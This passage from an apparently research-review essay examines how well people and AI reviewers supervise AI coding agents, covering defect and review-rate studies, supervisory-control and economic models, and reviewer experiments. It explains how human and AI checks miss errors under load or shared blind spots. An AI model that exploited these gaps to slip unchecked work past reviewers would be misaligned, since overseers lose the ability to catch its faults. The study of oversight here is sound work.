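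He and his colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, which seems right, but it's harder to say whether it held steady. The code may have been as sound as before, its errors may take longer to surface, or reverts and follow-up fixes may be too crude a measure to show a change.

#### Perhaps the code was sound

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests in open-source projects. The agents' pull requests were consistently less likely to contain commits (saved sets of changes) later found to have introduced a bug.

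The method finds commits whose messages contain words such as "fix" or "crash", then traces the repaired lines back to whoever last changed them. It counts a bug only after someone has found and fixed it, so code that few people have run, or whose bugs nobody has fixed, appears bug-free.

#### Perhaps the errors surface later

In He and colleagues' study of a company, the follow-up check ended 14 days after the merge, and AI-written code grew fastest in the last few months of the study. Most errors that took half a year to cause trouble would therefore be missing from the results.

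Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined how long such problems last. They collected 302,600 commits that openly credited an AI tool, from 6,299 open-source repositories, and ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems introduced were still in the latest version of the repositories.

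Older problems were about as likely to survive as newer ones, with 22.8% of those more than nine months old remaining, compared with 21.3% of those under three months old. Developers probably fix or delete many problems within weeks and then leave the rest alone, since steady work on the backlog should have left a smaller share of the older ones.

Many of the surviving problems are trivial. Of all the problems the checkers found, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Most of these wouldn't be worth reverting a change over. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Some bugs also lasted well beyond two weeks. In one widely used tool, a Devin agent's code referred to a variable that didn't exist, and the maintainer took 42 days to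 fix the error.

Liu and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison, so their figures can't show that problems last longer in AI-written code than in code people write. In a hand-checked sample, about 14% of the problems the checkers reported were false alarms.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Code in the Wild* that, in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, defects introduced by AI last longer and spread to more files when review is shallow. But they used a classifier to guess which code AI had written, and they tested it against human code from 2008 to 2010, so it may be worse at telling AI code from what people write today.

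#### Perhaps the measure is too coarse

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) provide the strongest evidence that reverts and follow-up fixes are poor measures. They followed merged pull requests from five coding agents and from humans in the same popular open-source repositories, tracing fixes file by file. Most of the pull requests dated from the first half of 2025.

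For each merged pull request, they first looked for a bug fix merged within the next 30 days that changed at least one of the same files. Of the agents' merged pull requests, 22.9% had one. They then checked whether each fix repaired something the earlier change had broken. Two people labelled a sample, and a language model judged the rest. People later reviewed 60 pairs that the model had called direct repairs and agreed with 54. Only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had a fix that passed this test, so about four in five of those with a later fix to the same files had none that directly repaired them.

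Even when the researchers counted only direct repairs, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's over the same months. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39.

He and colleagues had no file-level data, so they counted any bug fix by the same author in the same repository. Authors opened such a fix within a week after 45.5% of pull requests. If the true rate of direct repairs was near the 2–4% in open source, most of the fixes they counted were not direct repairs, and a difference of one or two percentage points would be very hard to see.

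Reverts are also an imperfect measure of faulty code. He and colleagues measured the share of a developer's pull requests that were reverts, which attributes each revert to whoever opened it, not to whoever wrote the faulty code. Teams may also be reverting less because they have less reason to undo a whole change when an agent can repair it in minutes. In the open-source data, the agent that wrote the faulty change also wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes.

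Bug fixes at the company grew faster than its other work. By April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be repairs to new AI code or to old faults that nobody previously had time for. Open-source records are similarly ambiguous. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports that after projects adopted AI, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits, while the number of issues labelled as bugs barely changed.

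The coarse measure probably explains most of the flat result, and errors that surface late may explain some of the rest. But the file-by-file evidence is mildly reassuring. Over 95% of the agents' merged changes needed no verified repair within a month, even though these agents, from early 2025, were much weaker than today's. Half of the verified repairs came within a week.

Even at an unchanged error rate, though, this company's 3.1-fold rise in pull requests would mean 3.1 times as many escaped defects.

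### Review rates across 224 organisations

One company's decision to automate review might not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) mainly proposes a way to test whether staff understand their own projects, but it also measures how often people review code in public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

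The share of merged pull requests that received a human review stayed at about 80% for those with no sign of AI. It was usually lower for those with signs of AI, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

That gap depends on how the average is weighted. In June 2026, counting every pull request equally, people reviewed 78.8% of the non-AI pull requests and 71.2% of the AI ones. When Bodkin and colleagues calculated a rate for each repository and weighted it by the number of regular contributors, the averages were 78.2% for non-AI pull requests and 78.1% for AI ones.

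Both calculations are correct. Counting pull requests equally shows that an AI-written change was less likely to get a human review. But AI made no difference in most well-staffed projects, and weighting by contributors reflects this because it describes what a typical developer would see. The difference between the results must come largely from repositories where few people merge a great many AI-written changes. A company can check for this problem by looking at its busiest repositories separately, because an average across teams could hide them.

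#### Accounts that submit hundreds of changes

Review was much rarer for "fleet operators", Bodkin and colleagues' term for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. By June 2026, 19.8% of their merged pull requests had received a human review. These accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the spring of 2026.

The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether they used AI, so this may not show what happens when one person runs many agents. Some of the account holders surely do, but people reviewed only about half of such accounts' pull requests in early 2024, before agents could have been responsible.

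The decline since then is also less clear than it looks, because most of it came from repositories that became active later. In repositories active in every quarter of the study, the monthly review rate for these accounts was 44–55% in early 2024 and 42–53% in spring 2026, after a dip to around 30% that winter. The figures do support the conclusion that very high volume goes with little review, and that more code now arrives this way.

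#### Fewer comments per line

Reviewers commented less almost everywhere. In early 2024, they left about four comments per thousand changed lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.8 in pull requests with no sign of AI and 1.4 in those with signs of it.

Part of that fall occurred because pull requests got longer. Monthly figures from Bodkin and colleagues imply that the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while comments per pull request fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. The line counts include machine-generated files that no one would read, so reviewers' attention probably fell by less than the halved rate suggests.

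AI-written pull requests also received about 1.1 comments each in June 2026, although they were even longer, at around 770 lines. Yet *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 61.1% of practitioners said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code. They may get that evidence by running the code or reading the tests, which leaves no comments, or they may intend to be stricter but not have the time.

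#### Code that hides its origin

All these comparisons depend on knowing which code AI wrote. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of AI in 17% of pull requests by spring 2026 and call this a minimum, because some tools leave no trace and some projects erase the traces when they merge the code.

Many researchers identify an AI agent's commits by searching only for the agent's own account, which can miss most of them. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to late 2025. Searching only for its account would have found 3.3% of them. They also found that counting pull requests picks up almost entirely different agents than counting commits does.

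The "non-AI" group in any recent study therefore probably contains a good deal of AI-written code. This makes the two groups harder to compare, and may partly explain why comments per line fell so similarly in both.

Estimates of how much agent code people review also vary widely by sample. In Bodkin and colleagues' repositories, people reviewed about 70% of merged AI pull requests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Well-staffed AI projects probably review more than open-source projects in general.

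### Why agents' pull requests fail

Reviewers mostly reject agents' pull requests for reasons other than errors, so the rejection rate is a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 306 rejected bug fixes. Two researchers read their discussions and labelled them by hand. The most common reason for rejection was that the fix was no longer relevant. In 17.3% of cases the pull request had been inactive for a long time, and in 5.9% another one had replaced it. Poor implementation was the second most common reason.

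According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Ehsani and colleagues found that most rejected pull requests had been abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed their builds or tests, and that larger changes were less likely to be merged. Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 closed pull requests from agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) adds that 33% had no visible reason.

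An abandoned pull request may contain good code or an error that nobody looked for. Its rejection is therefore evidence about the reviewers' time and priorities, but little evidence about their ability to find faults.

Whether a pull request was merged is hardly more informative. Watanabe and colleagues found that most Claude Code pull requests were merged, but nearly half of those were merged only after a person had revised them. Counting merges would record these as successes for the agent, even though a supervisor had done part of the work. In a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, being merged was also a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

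Researchers disagree about whether agents' code needs more changes once it is in use. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) associates agents' contributions with more rewriting over time than human code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a separate analysis in which people changed agents' code less often, but the changes were more often corrections. Code can change frequently because it is faulty or because it is popular, so the reasons for changes matter more than the number of changes.

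### Much more code, a few more releases

The records discussed so far stop at the merge or soon after it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the extra code reaches users. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with people whose AI use went unrecorded.

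They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Level after adopting AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

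Commits rose by 180%, in other words, but releases, the published versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

Some of this rise may reflect people adopting tools just as they start a busy period. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, far too little to explain the rise among adopters of AI tools.

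Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines what the previous stage supplies with new human effort. How much AI can achieve then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one ingredient can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage, a model of this kind puts a ceiling on the gain from unlimited free code:

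maximum output = starting output × (1 ÷ human share of costs)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity. If human effort accounts for half the costs of a stage and σ is 0.25, the ceiling is the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26% until people worked faster or AI took over more of their work.

Code review is an obvious candidate for the human bottleneck, and the company records from He and colleagues fit this. But Demirer and colleagues' data don't separate review from the other work people do between a pull request and a release, such as deciding what to build, testing it and choosing when to publish. If releases now contain more changes than they used to, the number of releases also understates how much software reached users.

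The researchers therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, though the increase varies widely between marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them. Neither the marketplaces nor the public repositories cover software that companies and governments build for internal use, where the buyer has already decided to use the product.

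### Errors that leave no record

Suppose two reviewers each handle 200 pull requests, comment on 40 and approve the rest. One catches 15 of the 20 real errors, while the other catches five and uses the remaining comments to discuss variable names. A repository would hold nearly identical records for both because it doesn't list the errors in the code they reviewed.

An approval without comments is similarly ambiguous. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, discussed the code with the author in person, or approved it without reading it carefully. In the study by He and colleagues, the doubling of these approvals is worrying because the workload also doubled, but the approvals don't measure how many errors got through.

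The 84% rate of automated review means that a tool ran on 84% of pull requests, not that AI tools made up for the missing human attention. If the tool catches most of what a person would have caught, the company may be safer than it was in 2024, when software reviewed far fewer changes. But automated review adds little if it misses the same kind of error that the coding agent misses, such as the one in the January invoices.

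An auditor could reduce the uncertainty by re-reading a random sample of merged changes, especially if the sample included some that people approved without comment and some that only a tool had reviewed. But the auditor would miss errors too, so measuring a detection rate still requires planting errors.

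## Why theory expects supervision to be hard

For decades before coding agents existed, psychologists and engineers studied how people supervise automated machines, mostly in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. They concluded that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that they lose the skills they need to take over from it. Economists now add that cheap production helps less than it seems to if checking stays expensive. Both arguments predict that supervisors of coding agents will let errors through, though parts of the older research depend on features of dials and alarms that code lacks.

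### What automation leaves for people

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who automates a plant gives the machine the tasks that are easy to specify and leaves the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Failures are unusual and take more skill to handle than normal running, but the operator has had less practice because the machine does the routine work.

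Bainbridge thought that two kinds of knowledge would weaken. Knowledge of how a plant behaves develops through use and feedback, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Knowledge of what the plant is doing now takes time to build, which is why manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were "riding on their skills" from running them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

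The paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies. Several of these compared experienced and inexperienced operators who had to move a process to a new level. The experienced operators made few adjustments and got there smoothly, while the inexperienced ones overshot in both directions. These studies show that practice matters, but not how quickly an expert loses the skill without it.

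The point about knowledge applies to code review, because someone who reviews an agent's duplicate-invoice check may never have worked in the payment code, but the one about hand skills doesn't, since rejecting a pull request takes no sense of timing. Reviewers also have a large advantage over plant operators because a pull request doesn't change while they read it, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be "impressive problem solvers". Code review should therefore be easier than an emergency takeover, unless a long queue puts reviewers under time pressure.

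Bainbridge also pointed out that a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is often too strong for code, because a reviewer who couldn't have written a fast sorting routine can still run it and check whether the list comes out in order. The description is much more accurate when the reviewer doesn't know what the right answer looks like, as with the January invoices.

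*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the general name for this kind of work, supervisory control, which means starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that otherwise runs automatically. In a text hosted by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan divides the work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

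With a coding agent, planning means deciding what the payment program should do, and programming means writing the agent's instruction. Code review covers only some of the monitoring and diagnosing. The invoice error can enter during planning, before there is any code to review, so a company that improves only its code review will miss it. Sheridan's list describes the work well but doesn't predict how often supervisors fail. The 1984 report, from a workshop of nine experts, concluded that no single model of supervisory control was adequate. It also warned that supervisory control systems still depend on human decisions and are vulnerable to errors in those decisions.

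### The limits of attention

Bainbridge's case against monitoring relied on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial and report its occasional double steps. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display where very little happens. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A 2008 review by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, cited in Radpour's *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), attributes it to effort, because watching for rare events is hard and stressful even though it looks passive.

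This research applies most directly to a human on the loop who watches an agent's activity scroll past. Code reviewers set their own pace and have something to work out on most lines, so half an hour isn't a sensible limit for a review session. Bainbridge's remark about logs may be more relevant. Plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and they can presumably click "approve" just as inattentively.

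People also neglect to monitor automation because they have other things to do. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and explained that people with several tasks shift their attention from the automated one to those that won't get done otherwise. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) summarises the result as less scrutiny for automated channels. In the experiments, both experts and novices did this, and simple practice didn't stop it. Dividing time this way is usually reasonable, which is partly why telling people to be careful may not work.

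Complacency is probably the finding that transfers best to software. In a typical experiment, people steered by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. Code reviewers likewise divide their attention between a colleague's pull request and their own work, which has its own deadline. If anything, code is harder to check, because a reviewer can read attentively and still miss a subtle bug, whereas a failed gauge is obvious to anyone who looks.

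People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner on each picture. These percentages won't carry over to code, because reviewers study it for longer and can run it, but the temptation to stop early probably will.

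*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where mistakes are costly, concludes from this effect that AI output can become more expensive to check as it gets more accurate. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show in a model that a firm must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI gets more accurate.

Better agents can still let fewer defects per change escape review, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent improves from 10 faulty changes in every 100 to one, and that reviewers respond by catching 30% of errors instead of 60%. Escaped defects fall from 4 to 0.7 per 100 changes, and would fall to one even if reviewers caught nothing. The total number of escaped defects rises only if the number of changes grows faster than this rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three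 times as many applications and halves its error rate, so its harmful approvals rise by half.

### When checking limits output

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on two costs, the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the first. Human time and experience limit how far the second can fall. The distance between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and work falls into four zones:

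| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A check for duplicate invoices with a good set of test invoices is in the safe industrial zone. An agent's weekend rewrite of the whole payment system may be in the runaway risk zone, where the theory predicts trouble. Competition pushes firms to release unchecked work because they keep the savings while their customers and the public bear part of the risk.

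Catalini and colleagues also expect the number of people who can check AI's work to shrink. Beginners learn to judge work by doing it, and firms are automating the work that beginners do. Experts are also turning their judgement into training data for systems that may replace them.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that checking will remain limited by human time. Catalini and colleagues accept that three things could ease this limit: tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read, AI-driven practice that trains experts faster, and systems that fall back on safe behaviour when oversight fails. Their argument is therefore a warning about what could happen if the limit remains, although the paper's term "Hollow Economy" can make it sound like a forecast.

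*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a simpler formula for how much output gets checked when people are short of time:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human checking load)

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume. If m is 20% and people have time for half of the rest, 60% gets checked. If the volume doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share checked falls to 40%. The formula describes only capacity, not whether the unchecked work contains errors or whether people choose the right work to check.

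Choosing what to check also gets harder, according to a model of scientific peer review in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). Editors in the model can't observe a paper's quality directly, so they use its ambition as a clue, because weaker researchers find ambitious work hard to imitate. AI makes it easier to imitate. Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce stops increasing verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if editors respond as well as possible. The harm disappears when editors can observe quality directly.

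Software reviewers can no longer rely on a similar clue, the tidy pull-request description. Another part of Achim's model fits companies less well, because scientific reviewers are volunteers who can withdraw when the papers get worse, whereas companies pay engineers to review. Volunteer maintainers of open-source projects are closer to the model's reviewers.

### A model in which people check better

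The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb start from the same fact, that human time is limited, and reach a more hopeful conclusion. In *O-Ring Automation*, they model a product's quality by multiplying together the quality of every task behind it, so one bad task spoils the whole. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can take more care over strategy.

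In an invented example, an engineer completes ten changes in an eight-hour day, spending five hours writing and three hours checking, which is 18 minutes of checking per change. If an agent does all the writing and the engineer still completes ten changes, each can get 48 minutes. But if the employer now expects 40 changes, each gets 12 minutes. Checking time per change falls below the original 18 minutes at about 27 changes a day, or fewer once the engineer has spent time instructing the agent.

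The optimists and pessimists therefore disagree largely about what firms do with the time AI saves. The company He and colleagues followed has so far used it to make more changes. Gans doesn't claim the benefit is automatic, and adds that firms may redesign jobs after automating part of them. A hospital whose AI reads scans could ask its radiologists to monitor the AI as well, or hire a specialist to do it. A software company could likewise leave supervision with every engineer or create separate jobs for it.

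A more radical model by the economist Pascual Restrepo drops the human limit. As Catalini and colleagues describe it, machines eventually do every task that growth depends on, the economy grows with computing power, and living standards can rise without human work. Catalini and colleagues reply that unchecked output can grow by producing more things nobody wanted. The dispute is over whether machines can also do the checking, including working out what people meant. If they can, human supervision is a temporary bottleneck.

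### Overloaded reviewers and escaped defects

The detection rate will probably fall as volume rises. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose tasks wait in line for human attention. If everything else stays the same, the average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. That number is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy. Near full capacity, every extra minute spent on one change delays many others. It is then rational, even for reviewers who are neither lazy nor biased, to approve more of the changes that look safe without close checking and to spend less time on the rest.

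The table uses invented numbers to show the effect on escaped defects, which equal changes × defect rate × (1 − detection rate):

| | Changes | Defect rate | Detection rate | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 10% | 60% | 4 |
| Volume doubles | 200 | 10% | 60% | 8 |
| Reviewers also check less | 200 | 10% | 45% | 11 |
| Better detection | 200 | 10% | 80% | 4 |
| Better code | 200 | 3.6% | 45% | 4 |

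Output doubles, but escaped defects nearly triple. To get back to four escaped defects, the team has to raise its detection rate to 80%, well above where it started, or cut the defect rate by almost two thirds.

The drop in detection from 60% to 45% needn't involve much neglect. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra hour of review catches fewer errors than the last. In the simplest version of their formula, where enough review would catch everything, detection falls that far when reviewers spend about 35% less time on each change. With twice as many changes, these reviewers would spend 30% more time on review in total but let through almost three times as many defects.

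Some escaped defects come back as repairs, which make the queue longer. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can end a team's overload only if enough of the work goes through it and if review plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the job by hand. Suppose a change takes four hours by hand, and reviewing the agent's version takes one. With a 20% chance of a five-hour repair, the expected total is two hours, and AI helps. With a 40% chance of a ten-hour repair, the total is five hours, and AI makes the overload worse. Even when the average falls, waits can grow, because a few very long repairs hold up everything behind them. In the model, people do the repairs, so this part of the argument would be weaker if agents fixed their own mistakes.

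### What a second checker adds

Adding an AI reviewer is an obvious way to raise the detection rate. Suppose a person misses 20 of every 100 errors and an AI reviewer misses 40. If their misses are independent, the AI misses 40% of the 20 that the person missed, so eight errors get past both. Radpour uses the same figures to argue that even a mediocre AI checker is worth having. The AI helps most when the person is tired. If the person catches only half the errors and the AI catches 70%, together they miss 15% instead of 50%.

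But if the AI misses every error that the person misses, 20 still get through. The number for a given team could be anywhere between eight and 20, or below eight if the person and the AI are good at catching different errors. The overlap between the errors they miss can matter more than the AI's own detection rate.

One reason to expect human and AI reviewers to miss some of the same faults is that both may search only for what they were told to look for. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla pasted into the image. Shin then gave AI models written radiology cases that contained a second, life-threatening problem. The models mentioned the problem almost every time when asked to report everything significant, but when asked for a detailed work-up of a nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6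 48% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an AI reviewer that checks code only against a written requirement could still miss a fault in the requirement.

An AI reviewer may overlap even more with the agent that wrote the code. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model can't find its own consistent errors by checking itself. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that Catalini calls using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut" because systems that share assumptions can reinforce each other's mistakes. However, in Shin's test of 24 cases, a separate AI critic with an open-ended task restored every omitted finding. A team may therefore be able to reduce the overlap by changing the second checker's task, as well as by using a different model.

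The person may also relax once the AI is there. If the person's miss rate rises from 20% to 50% and the AI misses 40% of errors, then 20% of errors escape both, even though their misses are still independent. That is the same share the person missed when working alone. Researchers can't tell from separate scores whether this happens, so they have to test the person and the AI together.

### Redesigning supervision

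The main reply to the pessimists is that supervision can take forms other than a person reading finished code. Bainbridge made a version of this reply in 1983, arguing that automatic alarms should watch for rare faults because people can't, and that displays should show target values next to actual ones. Automatic systems should also "fail obviously", because a machine that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it's too late. For a coding agent, that would mean stopping to report an unclear requirement instead of guessing. People should keep their skills through regular practice. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least experience.

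In software, tests can serve as the alarms. If automated tests raise the machine-checked share in *Execution and Evaluation*'s formula from 20% to 60%, 70% of the doubled output gets checked instead of 40%, with no extra human time. But Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Tests that an agent writes for its own code have this problem, as the January invoices showed. It helps if a person writes the important test cases before the agent starts, including one where a supplier reuses last year's invoice number.

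That moves the human work from reading code to specifying what the code should do, which also takes effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that automatic checks reduce the human effort in a job but can't remove the effort of deciding what is wanted. If 30 of the 100 decisions in a job are new, someone has to make those 30, however good the tests are. A job twice the size will have about 60 new decisions. Tests can therefore greatly reduce the effort of supervising each change, but the same few people still can't supervise an unlimited amount of work.

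Keeping tasks small should also help. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) recommends narrow requests and fixed time for review, arguing that the effort of oversight rises faster than the size and vagueness of the request. This is plausible, but the column is based on Garousi's experience of industry projects and eight sources, seven of them blogs and other practitioner writing.

Supervisors can also check some of the work thoroughly instead of all of it superficially. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, where people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, where they look for patterns across many outputs and change the system or how people use it. A third layer of oversight enforces laws and contracts. Attention lapses cause most of their harm in real-time oversight, because someone studying a month of results can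 take their time.

Sampling works well for detecting common errors. If an auditor re-reads a random 50 of the 200 changes from which 11 defects escaped, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one defective change and will include nearly three on average. An auditor who recognises 80% of the defects will find about two. That is enough to show that review is missing defects, and perhaps why, but about nine remain in the software. Sampling is much weaker against a single disastrous error, which has a 75% chance of being outside the sample. A team would do better to read every change that could cause serious harm, such as those to payments or security, and sample the rest.

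## Experiments on reviewing AI-written code

In experiments where researchers knew which answers were wrong, people found about half of the errors in AI-written code, and starting from an AI-written review didn't raise that share. AI reviewers working alone now find most of the bugs in some tests. In others, they miss the same bug every time, usually because recognising it takes knowledge that isn't in the code.

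### The effect of an AI label

Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether reviewers also read it differently. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, but people had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, and other participants saw each labelled passage without its label. A consistent difference in reading would therefore have come from the label.

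Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a complex 25-line passage, but made almost no difference on the shortest passages. But their eyes jumped the same distance across the code with or without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equal thoroughness. Jump length is a rough measure, and the extra time may have been useful, since an earlier study found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many the participants found.

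Seven participants compared the labelled code with the prompt printed above it to check whether the AI had followed it. That check is sensible, but it can't reveal a mistake in the prompt, such as an instruction about duplicate invoices that doesn't account for the January numbering.

A label can also affect which code people prefer. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals two fixes for each of four real security flaws and asked which was better. AI had written every fix, but after each choice the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two and let them choose again. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, though most ignored the information. The experiment measured preferences rather than errors found, so someone who switched because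 of the label showed distrust of AI without having found anything wrong with the code.

### How many errors people find

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* gives the clearest rate at which people detect errors. Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Each participant saw ten, some correct and some wrong, alongside the function they described. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, so the errors occurred naturally.

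Participants rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones. This is better than guessing, because a guesser would reject both kinds equally often. More worryingly, participants were just as confident about the wrong assertions as about the correct ones, at around 4 out of 5.

Many of the errors were easy to overlook. For example, one function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, without duplicates. The faulty assertion about its output worked for most lists but would reject a correct answer if the first list contained a shared number twice, so a programmer who considered only lists without repeats would miss the error.

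AI-written explanations of the assertions didn't help overall. Inaccurate explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones did, and they made people more confident than having no explanation did. Coding agents attach a similar explanation to every pull request, so this result may matter more than the detection rate. The experiment's main weakness is that participants judged assertions of about a line, written by older models, in an online questionnaire rather than in a code base they knew.

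Reviewers also have to notice what is missing. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), researchers watched 14 professional engineers with one to five years' experience complete coding tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks, such as letting users update their profiles, raised security questions that the instructions didn't mention. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught a security flaw that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

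One of the two engineers read the code and saw that it took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The answer included a risk the engineer admitted not having thought of, that an attacker could overload the system.

Two out of 14 counts people and can't be read as the share of errors found, because participants chose different tasks and the AI wrote different code each time. The stakes were also low, and one engineer said the result wouldn't have been good enough at work. But the researchers had interviewed every participant about security just before the task, which should have made them more alert than usual. Bappy and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it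 was secure. The assistants from that experiment are long obsolete, but the misplaced confidence resembles what Kaufman and Murali found four years later.

People seem to do better when they can run the code and see it fail. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked on programming problems with AI-written code that could contain the AI's own bugs or small bugs that researchers had planted. About 90% of 2,636 sessions ended in success. A student could succeed by testing the code and trying again without locating the bug, so this isn't a detection rate. Still, the result suggests that a clear test of success can make up for a good deal of imperfect reading of the code.

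### When maintainers review code that passed its tests

Code that passes automated tests often doesn't satisfy a project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives coding agents real problems from open-source projects and checks their solutions with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

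The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

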